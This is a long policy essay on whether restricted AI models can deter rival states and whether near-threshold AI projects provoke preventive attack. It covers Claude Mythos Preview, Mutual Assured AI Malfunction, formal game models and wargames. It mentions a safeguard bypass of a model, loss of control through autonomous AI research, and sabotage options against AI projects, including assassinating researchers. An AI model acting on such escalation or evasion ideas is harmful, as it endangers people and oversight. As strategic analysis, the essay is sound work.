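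Breakout time is useful mainly for activities that need a lot of computing power. Automating AI research or training a stronger model takes many chips for weeks or months, so a regulator who can count chips can estimate how long it would take and perhaps step in. Hacking with an existing model takes two servers, so breakout time lasts only until someone steals the weights or, at the latest, until open-weight developers catch up. AISI describes the open-weight lag as time for defenders to prepare, but four to eight months is not long to repair the world's software, and defenders can use the time only if they get access to the restricted model before attackers do.

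## Can an unreleased model deter a rival state?

A government may hope that a restricted model held by one of its developers will make rival states more cautious until others catch up. A rival might drop a hacking campaign because the model has already found and fixed the flaws its hackers meant to use, which would be deterrence by denial. Or it might call off a naval blockade because it expects the other side to respond by using the model to attack its power grid, which would be deterrence by punishment.

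A state without a bomb has to build one before it can retaliate, but a withheld model is ready to run. The threat weakens for a different reason, which is that the target can repair its software. The inequality for nuclear latency therefore needs only small changes. H, the harm the model could do to the rival, replaces the cost of a nuclear-armed enemy, and r, the share of that harm still possible after repairs, replaces the discount for delay. The chances that the holder uses the model are a if the rival acts and n if it doesn't, so a hostile act that gains B pays when

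B > (a − n) × r × H

Suppose H is 100, r is 0.9, a is 50% and n is 10%. The rival will give up any act worth less than 36 to it. If it thinks it has a 40% chance of being hacked anyway (n = 40%), it will give up only acts worth less than 9. If it also repairs enough to lower r to 0.3, the threshold falls to 3. These numbers are invented. The three conditions that Fuhrmann restated in August 2026 correspond to terms in the inequality. The technical means determine H, reassurance keeps n low, and high stakes raise a.

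### Showing a capability without losing it

A capability can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. Syria's hidden reactor didn't deter anyone, and neither would a model that a company kept entirely secret. Governments sometimes only hint at their secret capabilities. After his May 2026 summit in Beijing, President Trump said he had told President Xi, "We do a lot of stuff to you that you don't know about," according to NDTV's *We Spy Like Hell On Them*. That may make China warier in general, but Chinese officials can't tell from it which acts would bring a response or how severe the response would be.

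A state has trouble proving that it can hack a rival, because an attack usually depends on a flaw that the target doesn't know about. A state that proves its skill by breaking into a rival's network shows the rival what to fix. AI eases this problem because a model's value lies mainly in finding new flaws. A developer can demonstrate the model on widely used software, let the owners fix the flaws it finds, and leave rivals to work out what it could do to their own software.

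Anthropic did roughly this with Claude Mythos Preview. It described a few flaws that had already been fixed, and for others it published cryptographic commitments, which are short codes computed from a document. The code doesn't reveal the document, but once the document is public anyone can check that the two match. Anthropic can later prove that it knew about a flaw in April. Until then a sceptical rival learns nothing from the code, so tests by a body such as AISI are more persuasive.

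The rival can also make repairs without knowing which flaws the model has found, by disconnecting important systems or replacing old software, but this is slow. Krishnan (2026), in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, points out that an attacker needs one flaw while a defender has to fix them all, and that nobody can halt a nuclear reactor every time its software needs a patch. He is writing about American infrastructure, but the point applies to China's as well. A government threatening a rival's power grid therefore also has to consider the flaws in its own.

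### Reassurance and stakes

Reassurance is probably the hardest condition for a hacking model to meet. States hack each other in peacetime, as Trump acknowledged to reporters ("what they do, we do too"). If China expects American agencies to use the best available model against it regardless of how it behaves, it gains little by holding back.

Inspectors cannot confirm that a country has left a model unused, because running it doesn't consume it and a skilled intruder leaves few traces. The closest equivalent to a restrained nuclear programme might be a model that its owner uses only to find flaws so they can be repaired, sharing the fixes with every country at once. Giving China access to the model would be even more reassuring, but it would also give China the capability.

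A threat to hack a rival with a model is easier to believe than a threat to build a bomb. Using a model doesn't take years or break a treaty commitment, so a government might plausibly do it over a fairly serious dispute. But a rival that wants something badly enough may accept the damage, and if the rival has nuclear weapons, the model's owner must worry about escalation. The threat is probably most useful in disputes that matter a good deal to both sides but are not vital to the rival.

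### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

The best test so far is Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic revealed by accident. In late March 2026, security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished files that the company had left open to the public, including a draft announcement of the model. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* recounts how this forced Anthropic to confirm the model's existence and bring its announcement forward to 7 April. Because foreign governments first heard of the model through a mistake, the disclosure was a poor deterrent signal.

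Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it would not release the model to the public. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask the model in the evening for a way into a system and have a working attack the next morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. At the time of the announcement, more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired.

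Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free usage to find and fix flaws in their own systems before anyone else found them. This strengthens deterrence by denial, since attacks on these companies are less likely to succeed when their software is better. But it also weakens deterrence by punishment, because every repair removes a flaw that an American attacker could have used.

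Anthropic briefed US cybersecurity officials and CAISI before the announcement. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks to warn them about the risk. British financial regulators held urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre. Both governments were concerned with protecting their own banks, and neither is known to have used the announcement to warn a rival.

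ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translated a range of Chinese commentary and found that few observers loudly doubted Anthropic's claims. It described the mood as slightly grudging esteem. A publication for entrepreneurs suggested that Anthropic could earn more by collecting "protection money" from firms it agreed to defend than by selling the model openly. It also warned that trailing companies would no longer be able to distil the best models, or even learn how they work. Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC worried that Chinese companies, shut out of Glasswing, would have to find the same flaws themselves and would stay exposed for longer. None of the translated pieces argued that China should hold back from anything as a result.

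Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos* points out that no company or government in Europe, or in any other middle power, was a known member of Glasswing at the start. Britain was a partial exception because AISI had tested the model. Germany's cybersecurity agency warned about the effect on European security and sovereignty. Most of these countries are American allies, so they feared dependence on a foreign company rather than attack.

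Later in April, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic at a meeting in Singapore to give China access to the model, and the company refused. Ámbito's *China intentó acceder a un avanzado modelo de inteligencia artificial de Anthropic* reports that the request caused concern on the White House's National Security Council. The request was not a formal government one, but American officials thought Beijing had probably approved it.

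In June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. Anthropic withdrew both. The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026) reported that the company believed the government acted because it had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Two weeks later the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies and institutions, all American, were to get it.

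By August Chinese officials were worried that the United States could use models like Mythos as offensive weapons, and were asking why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in NDTV Profit's *China Is Getting More Anxious About Mythos Before Trump Meets Xi*. Beijing was preparing no immediate action against American AI companies, they said, but was drafting responses in case Washington moved against Chinese ones. In September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in an article about threats to critical infrastructure. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

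### Was China deterred?

A reaction counts as deterrence only if a rival gives up something it would otherwise have done, and most of the recorded reactions don't meet that condition.

| What happened | What it most likely was |
|---|---|
| Chen's article and the worries of Chinese officials | Alarm |
| Talks between Beijing and Chinese AI companies about the risks of their own models; a new Chinese governance framework | Precaution at home |
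| Bank briefings in Washington and London; Project Glasswing | Defensive repair |
| The request for access in Singapore; alleged distillation of American models | Catching up |
| No immediate Chinese action against Anthropic | Possibly restraint |

The last row is the only possible case of deterrence, and it has better explanations. China wanted a friendly atmosphere before Xi's visit to the United States on 24 September. Anthropic also does no business in China, so sanctions would hardly have hurt it. The action Beijing refrained from was a commercial penalty, which a hacking model wouldn't be expected to deter.

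The number of cyberattacks might be better evidence. Martin writes that reports of software flaws reached record levels after June, but that nobody had yet seen a proportionate rise in attacks. Fear of retaliation could be part of the reason, but attackers may also have lacked access to the best models, or may have broken in without anyone noticing. In September, the US government reportedly planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks at the summit (Stan, 2026, *What the US-China AI talks are really about*). It would have had less reason to do so if it had been confident that its lead had already deterred China.

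Some of China's complaints were really about other disputes. Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University on China's fear that the United States may use "security" as a reason to hold back its technology. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for continued limits on chip sales, the state-run Global Times described his essay as a "Cold War playbook". Chinese officials who want chips have a reason to sound threatened, and American companies seeking protection also have a reason to make their AI seem like a threat.

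A few months without a major cyberattack would be weak evidence of deterrence, even if outsiders could see every attack. Suppose that without any deterrence China would launch one major cyberattack on the United States every two years on average, at random times. The chance of no attacks in the eight months from April to December would be e^(−0.5 × 8/12), or 72%. It would take six years for the chance of seeing no attacks to fall to 5%.

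No lead in AI is likely to last that long. Krishnan cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos in six to 18 months. According to Ámbito, American officials thought America's lead over China had grown from about six months to at least nine. OpenAI was supposedly six months behind Anthropic, yet GPT-5.5 made a similar leap on AISI's hacking tests in the same month. So researchers will probably never be able to tell from the absence of attacks whether any particular model deterred them.

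A better test would be a crisis in which one government backed a specific demand by threatening to use an unreleased model and the other government gave way. No such crisis is known. If one occurred, historians might still need the records of the government that gave way to find out why it did.

### Nuclear weapons and the value of an AI lead

All the states that the United States would most want to deter with AI, including China, have nuclear weapons, except Iran. The political scientist James Fearon argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that this sharply limits what an AI lead can achieve. A nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. America's far larger arsenal has not given the United States any noticeable power to make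 the Kim government stop building more weapons.

Fearon writes that before nuclear weapons, conflicts between major powers were like wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. Conflicts between nuclear states are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. An AI lead makes a state stronger, but it doesn't make the state care more about a particular dispute, such as one over Taiwan.

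To escape nuclear retaliation, the leading state would need either to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in one surprise attack or to stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon thinks both are very unlikely, even with AI far beyond today's. The attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment, in an operation with thousands of steps that it could never rehearse under real conditions. The target could also add decoys or move its weapons unpredictably.

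If a country has 200 warheads and an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance that none survives is only 13%. At 99.9% it is 82%, which leaves nearly a one-in-five chance of nuclear retaliation. A cyberattack on the command system could in principle disable all the weapons together, so assuming independence may overstate the defender's ability to retaliate. Fearon replies that the weapons would be disabled only temporarily, and that states can isolate command systems from outside networks more rigorously than they do now.

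A perfect missile shield does not solve the problem either, because a state can smuggle bombs into an enemy's country or deliver them by sea. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Fearon's answer fails only if AI can do something like control officials' minds, and he concedes that he has no reply to that.

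The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and produce. The state leading in AI could then quickly build enough to make a disarming strike realistic, and a rival with weaker AI couldn't build countermeasures fast enough. This partly avoids Fearon's objection about complexity, because an attacker with plenty of cheap missiles can send several at each target, though extra missiles don't help against submarines it hasn't located.

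Fearon agrees that AI's most important military effect may be on weapons factories, so the disagreement is over whether hiding warheads will remain cheaper than hunting them. So far it has, and a state leading in AI would need to be very confident that this had changed before risking its cities. Neither argument implies that a model like Mythos has that kind of military power today.

A leader that broke a rival's ability to retaliate would gain enormously. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani describe that ability as the central pillar of nuclear deterrence. The period before the leader can break it may be more dangerous than the lead itself. Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear states that doubt they could strike back to be more likely to adopt AI in ways that could make a conflict escalate at machine speed. A lead that seemed to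 threaten China's arsenal might therefore make China's forces quicker to fire.

Fearon thinks AI could have more effect below the nuclear level. An early user might seize or hold marginal territory, and a large hacking advantage might cripple an opponent's military communications for a while. He also observes that widespread hacking should weaken a commander's confidence in any complicated operation, because an enemy may have got into the equipment. This is probably the most plausible way for a restricted model to deter. Doubt that its ships, missiles and radios would all work on the day of an invasion could deter China even if it didn't believe any particular threat. The doubt would weaken once China had a model good enough to search its own systems for intruders.

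### When a company holds the model

A state cannot deter a rival with a capability that someone else controls. In late February 2026, about six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos, the Trump administration told government agencies and defence contractors to stop working with the company. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models in autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as it usually does only with firms linked to foreign adversaries. A judge blocked the measures, but an appeals court declined to suspend the blacklisting, which left Anthropic shut out of defence contracts while the case continued.

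A president who threatened China with Mythos in April would therefore have been relying on a tool that his own defence department had blacklisted. Other agencies could still work with the company, and the government could have turned to OpenAI once GPT-5.5 was ready. But Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, is right that these companies operate largely outside government authority. The June order showed that Washington could stop Anthropic from sharing a model with foreigners. Deterrence also requires the power to make the company use the model against a rival state, or help the military do so, and the order didn't show that Washington has it.

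Intelligence agencies built earlier cyberweapons and knew who was allowed to use them, but could still lose control of the weapons. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, and others used them in attacks that cost about $10 billion worldwide. A company developed Mythos as part of its product plan, so the company's first concern is its customers.

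Chinese officials may not care about the difference between Anthropic and the US government. Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University, told reporters that part of China's worry is that American AI companies could collect data and share it with the government or military. If Beijing assumes that Anthropic and the Pentagon will act together in a crisis, the threat works despite their court case. But reassuring Beijing becomes harder, because Anthropic can't promise what American intelligence agencies will do, and the government can't easily promise what several competing companies will do with models it doesn't control.

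A company cannot lawfully hack a foreign state on its own, so the punishment it can threaten is to cut off service. Anthropic had already blocked Chinese-controlled companies in 2025, so it had no service left to withdraw from them. Customers in allied countries have much more to lose. The June order covered them too. Washington eased it two weeks later, but only for trusted American organisations, so a German bank, like a Chinese one, still had no right to use Mythos 5.

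## Does a model close to a dangerous threshold provoke preventive attack?

A restricted model might alarm a rival state without making it more cautious. If Chinese leaders came to believe that an American company's next model would leave China at America's mercy, they might try to stop the company from finishing it. The political scientist Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, describes many ways to do this. An attacker could bomb a data centre, cut its power, corrupt a training run or threaten the researchers. These acts differ so much in cost and risk that a near-threshold model could make some likely while others remained almost unthinkable.

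### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides would rather keep, so there is nearly always some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argued that one reason states may fail to reach a settlement is the commitment problem. A state that expects to become much weaker may fight now because its rival cannot make a binding promise to show restraint later. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that this can lead to fighting when power shifts quickly and the shift is larger than what the two sides would save by keeping the peace.

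Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 to each. Either would have a 50% chance of winning a war today, and each would lose 0.1 from the fighting, whoever won. War is worth 0.4 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 0.4. Now suppose a new technology will soon cut one state's chance of winning to 10%. After that, the stronger state will never concede more than 0.2, because it could expect 0.8 from fighting.

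If the time before the shift makes up a tenth of what the weaker state cares about, peace is worth at most 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 to it, even if its rival hands over everything during that time. Fighting now is worth 0.4, so the weaker state does better to fight. A permanent equal split would give each side 0.5, but nothing would make the stronger state keep to it. If the weaker state's chance of winning were going to fall only to 45%, it could still insist on 0.35 later. Peace could then be worth up to 0.415 to the weaker state, which would have no reason to fight.

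In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that exceeds people in every strategically important field. The United States could promise not to use ASI to overthrow China's government, but other countries usually hold a state to its promises through trade, alliances and the threat of force, and those pressures would no longer work on a state that far ahead. Delaney suggests that Washington could build the promise into the AI itself, which would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. He doubts that Washington would restrict itself in this way. Beijing would also need a way to check that the rule was there.

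The United States might still have good reasons not to use its dominance. A confrontation with China could divert resources from a booming American economy, end profitable trade and, if some Chinese warheads survived, put American cities at risk. But a threatened government that relied on American restraint would be risking its survival.

The size of the shift in power depends on which threshold a model is near. A model that is critically good at hacking gives its owner an advantage that others can probably match within months. A model that could automate AI research might produce a lead that keeps growing, and the commitment problem is most serious for that kind of shift.

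### When would an attack be worth it?

A rough condition, which is only an illustration, is that a preventive attack pays when

q × π × L > C

where q is the chance that the attack works, π is the chance that the rival really is near the feared capability, L is the loss to the attacker if the rival gets there, and C is the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. Let π be 0.6, L be 100 and C be 30. An attack with an 80% chance of working has an expected benefit of 48, so it is worth making. If the chance of working is 20%, the benefit is 12 and it isn't. Copies of the model's weights held elsewhere could easily make that difference.

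An attack makes more sense before a model has finished training. OpenAI had already trained Astra when it announced its doubts about the model, and destroying a data centre would not have destroyed every copy. The company's next large training run would have been a better target, because it would have needed many thousands of chips working together for weeks.

An attack that only delays the rival averts only part of L, unless the attacker uses the time to catch up. The decision is just as sensitive to C. Suppose the attacker thinks nuclear war would be 20 times as bad as falling behind, or 2,000 on the same scale. An attack that adds one percentage point to the risk of nuclear war then raises C by 20, from 30 to 50, and even the attack with an 80% chance of working is no longer worth it.

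The table applies the condition to three kinds of attack. All the figures are invented, and L is 100 in every case. Each percentage is the lowest π at which the attack would be worthwhile.

| Attack | Chance of working | Cost in peacetime | π needed in peacetime | Cost during a war | π needed during a war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking a training run | 10% | 2 | 20% | 1 | 10% |
| Covert sabotage of power or cables | 20% | 15 | 75% | 5 | 25% |
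| Missile strikes on data centres | 50% | 200 | Never pays | 40 | 80% |

An attack that will probably fail can still be worth trying if the attacker would lose little by it. Mueller makes this point about defences, which discourage an attacker only if attacking already has serious drawbacks. The table also shows why a war that began over something else would be so dangerous for AI companies. If China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan, either might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it, and much of the harm from escalation would already have happened. Most attacks on nuclear sites before 2000 happened during wars already under way.

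### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some writers think the threat of preventive attack could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, if any state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Knowing this, each state would hold back. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed.

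Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the prediction that great powers would act to stop a rival from gaining superintelligence or losing control of it. The main danger they see is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development with full autonomy. A state that started one could turn a lead of a few months into superintelligence, and then into weapons that might undermine nuclear deterrence. It might also lose control of the result, which would frighten its allies as much as its enemies. They argue that several great powers have the means to intervene, because the largest data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

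Hendrycks and Khoja then propose ways to make this less chaotic. States would tell each other which activities they consider intolerable, and would start with mild sabotage so that the other side could back down. They would open their projects to inspection, and would avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that rivals took it as a bid for dominance. Delaney, drawing partly on *Superintelligence Strategy*, lists the possible steps from least to most severe:

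- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
- sabotage that nobody can trace, such as paying local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables
- frequent assassinations of leading researchers
- conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid
- tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
- nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would wreck electronics across a continent

Delaney estimates how likely this is to work, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of about 25%.

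Delaney's figures also imply about a 17% chance of a serious attack followed by American defiance, which is the path to a major war, though he does not spell this out. The chance that China attacks is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, and the United States then backs down in 60% of cases. In the other 40%, the attack fails to stop the race. These are one analyst's guesses, and lowering each of his three probabilities by ten percentage points would cut the chance that China attacks and the United States backs down from 25% to 15%.

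### Can a rival tell how close a developer is?

A state can use sabotage sensibly only if it knows roughly how far its rival has progressed. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what models are trained there or how capable they are. Delaney still expects China to follow American progress closely, because American companies' security probably won't keep its spies out. But he thinks China might misjudge what it learns, because many influential people there doubt that today's kind of AI will ever lead to superintelligence, and because forecasting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder than stealing facts about it.

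Critics of MAIM also worry that a rival would have too little time to respond. David Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. The chance of responding in time can depend heavily on this length, as a calculation like the one for treaty monitoring shows. Suppose a foreign intelligence service gets a decisive report every three months on average, at random times, and its government needs a month to decide and act. If the recursion takes 12 months, the chance that the first report comes too late is e^(−11/3), or about 3%. If it takes two months, the chance is e^(−1/3), or about 72%.

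A state may also attack a rival that is nowhere near a dangerous threshold. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) warns of premature attacks based on poor intelligence, according to the reply by Hendrycks and Khoja. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but say that it comes from racing to superintelligence, not from MAIM. They are partly right, because governments would be ignorant of each other's progress with or without MAIM. But a government that has prepared sabotage and announced that it will use it needs less convincing to act on a doubtful report.

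Critics also complain that the red lines are unclear. Nuclear deterrence depends on an obvious event, the launch of a weapon, while AI research becomes automated gradually. Delaney points out that a leader in AI could add chips and lengthen its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Delaney similarly notes that no rule specifies what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia is more careful than it would be if NATO countries never shot down aircraft.

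These comparisons concern acts that both sides can see, such as a grid failure or an aircraft crossing a border, so only the response is uncertain. With automated research, the act is uncertain too. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could not determine precisely how much the company's research had sped up, and a foreign government would have much less information. MAIM therefore depends heavily on the inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja present as a later, more stable stage.

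### Would the threat work, and would it stay limited?

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by one of the RAND critics, argues that the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks computing power is still concentrated enough to sabotage fairly easily. Both may be right, since stopping one training run is far easier than crippling an industry. But a company that lost one site could move the work to another, so a limited attack would probably cause only a short delay.

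Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat would deter anyone who believed it. A state that halts its AI project loses the project, and a state whose rival sabotages the project also loses it. Racing at least offers some chance of success. Let G be the gain from finishing, h the chance that a rival stops the project first, and K any further harm from the sabotage beyond losing the project. Racing is better than halting when

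(1 − h) × G > h × K

Suppose winning the race is worth G to a state, sabotage stops its project with probability h, and successful sabotage also imposes a further loss K. If K is zero, racing is worthwhile whenever sabotage might fail. If G is 100 and h is 80%, sabotage deters racing only if K is more than 25, so the attacker would have to do serious damage beyond the project itself. That additional damage makes the threat more effective but also more likely to start a war.

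Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. The threat would make that state spend money on protection instead of research, and might push it towards less dangerous methods. If it ignored early sabotage and refused to talk, others would at least know its intentions. They also reject the objection that victims couldn't identify a covert attacker. They say MAIM relies on disabling dangerous projects rather than retaliating, so nobody needs to know who did it. Anonymity helps the saboteur, but it is hard to reconcile with using mild sabotage as a warning, because a company that blames a software fault for its failed training run won't know it has been warned.

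They also compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. When they wrote in September 2025, the bombing of that June might have seemed a success, but a larger campaign followed eight months after that bombing. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them.

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja regard it as self-defence because they see the state that pursues total dominance as the aggressor. But Mueller notes that international law may permit a pre-emptive war and usually doesn't permit a preventive one. Most sabotage under MAIM would be preventive, even though Hendrycks and Khoja call it pre-emption.

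### What the formal models assume

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disputes the common expectation that a sufficiently terrible risk will make rivals cautious in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do any intellectual work that people can do. In his model, "preemption" means deploying AGI before the rival does, and the players cannot attack each other. Each player decides when to deploy. The first to deploy gets nearly all the benefit, but a catastrophe would harm both equally.

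Tan's model is in continuous time with an uncertain prize, but a one-step version with invented numbers shows the main idea. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deploying costs 10, and deployment brings a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which each player loses 300. Going first is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 300 − 10 = −110. Going second is worth −150, because the second player gets no prize and faces the same risk of catastrophe. Each player therefore hurries to go first, although both would be better off, at zero, if neither deployed.

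If the loss from the catastrophe is 3,000 instead, going first is worth −1,460 and coming second −1,500. The difference is still 40, because the expected loss from the catastrophe is the same either way. A player wants to go first if the prize exceeds 20, but deployment is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 320 with the original catastrophe or 3,020 with the larger one. Tan calls the range between 20 and the higher threshold the "suicide region", and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

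Tan finds two ways to close the region. The first is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the cost of catastrophe to both players, which is twice the cost to one. The second is to share the prize. In the one-step version, giving the second player 40% of it would remove any gain from going first. The liability would be hard to impose on a government, and nobody could collect it after an existential disaster, though he argues that the prospect of it would still deter.

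Tan's result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts earlier, with the United States and China choosing whether to cooperate. Its first game is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds powerful new weapons that come with AGI, repeated rounds, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, each of which makes the competition worse. Repetition usually helps in a prisoner's dilemma because a player can punish cheating in the next round, but it probably helps less when a country that falls behind may be too weak to punish anyone.

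Finally, Root adds shared dangers, such as AI misuse or loss of control over AI, which can make cooperation possible. The payoffs below are invented but have the same structure as his. The last two columns subtract 3 for shared risk whenever either country sabotages the other.

| Your choice | Rival cooperates | Rival sabotages | Rival cooperates, shared risk | Rival sabotages, shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
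| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Sabotage | 5 | 1 | 2 | −2 |

Without the shared risk, sabotage is the better choice whether the rival cooperates or sabotages. With it, cooperation is better if the rival cooperates, but sabotage is still better by 1 if the rival sabotages, because the risk cancels out as it does in Tan's model. Tan and Root therefore do not really contradict each other. A shared danger can restrain two states that each expect the other to hold back, but it does nothing once either is convinced that the other won't.

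This makes preventive attack more tempting in one respect, because a government that thinks its rival is already committed to deploying can't expect the danger to the rival itself to prevent deployment. If coming second also means losing nearly everything, as Tan assumes, L is as large as it can be. Neither model includes an estimate of how likely these conditions are, and the results depend largely on the assumption that the winner takes almost everything. If the follower can catch up in a few months, the prize is already partly shared.

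### What players do in exercises

RAND has run a series of exercises called the Day After AGI, in which participants play members of the Principals Committee, the group of senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the meeting. Each scenario presents an urgent crisis that is also a sign of where AI is heading, and the group must recommend a response.

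*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who believed AGI would give the first country to reach it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those procedures give people a chance to question whether the rival is really so close, so the people most convinced of the danger would be acting on the least scrutinised estimate of π.

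The board game Intelligence Rising has produced more violent results. Players represent important actors in the AI race, including the American and Chinese governments. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that governments in the game that see themselves falling behind sometimes resort to military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time. They also found that disrupting the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it and made the situation less stable.

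Both exercises show that intelligent people can persuade themselves to take drastic action when they believe a rival is about to win. They are poor evidence of how often real leaders would do so, because the designers choose scenarios about a race and the players face no real consequences for starting a war. Real governments have often considered attacking a rival's nuclear plants and then decided against it.

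### Why an attack may still be unlikely

Mueller argues that the AI race would cause a war only if it gave leaders a motive to use force and deterrence then failed. Most writing deals with the motive. But rival states have always had motives for war and have seldom fought, particularly since 1945, and Mueller sees no clear reason why deterrence should work less well over AI.

He adds that what leaders believe about AGI matters more than how close it is. A state might attack to stop a model that would never have worked, or ignore one that would have transformed the balance of power. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that shape the pressure for preventive war. Import AI, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, draws an awkward lesson from the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive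 Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, that war becomes more likely if people believe in powerful AI, and that explaining the technology to leaders could therefore be dangerous. Mueller advises a leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential, but he admits that Washington has much less influence on these beliefs than companies that need investors do.

Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content for Americans to reach AGI first, expecting to copy the research and put it to better use. An attack would then damage the project they were learning from. They might also doubt that Washington could control what a private company had built. Both beliefs would lower L, China's expected loss in the strike condition. If the prospect of catching up reduced L from 100 to 30, an attack with an 80% chance of working and a π of 0.6 would be worth only 14.4 (0.8 × 0.6 × 30), less than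 half its cost of 30.

This reason for restraint would weaken if the leader made catching up harder. Chip export controls slow a follower down, and better protection of model weights removes theft as an alternative to sabotage. Both may be good policies, but they raise the follower's expected loss. Hendrycks and Khoja think Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting their development. Russia could therefore be a greater danger than China here, although most discussion is about the United States and China, whose companies build the leading models.

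Mueller groups the ways to discourage an attack into three strategies, and each changes a different part of the condition.

| Strategy | Examples | Main effect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | Harden data centres, spread the work over several sites, disable the rival's means of attack | Lowers q | Expensive, and one weak point may be enough for an attacker |
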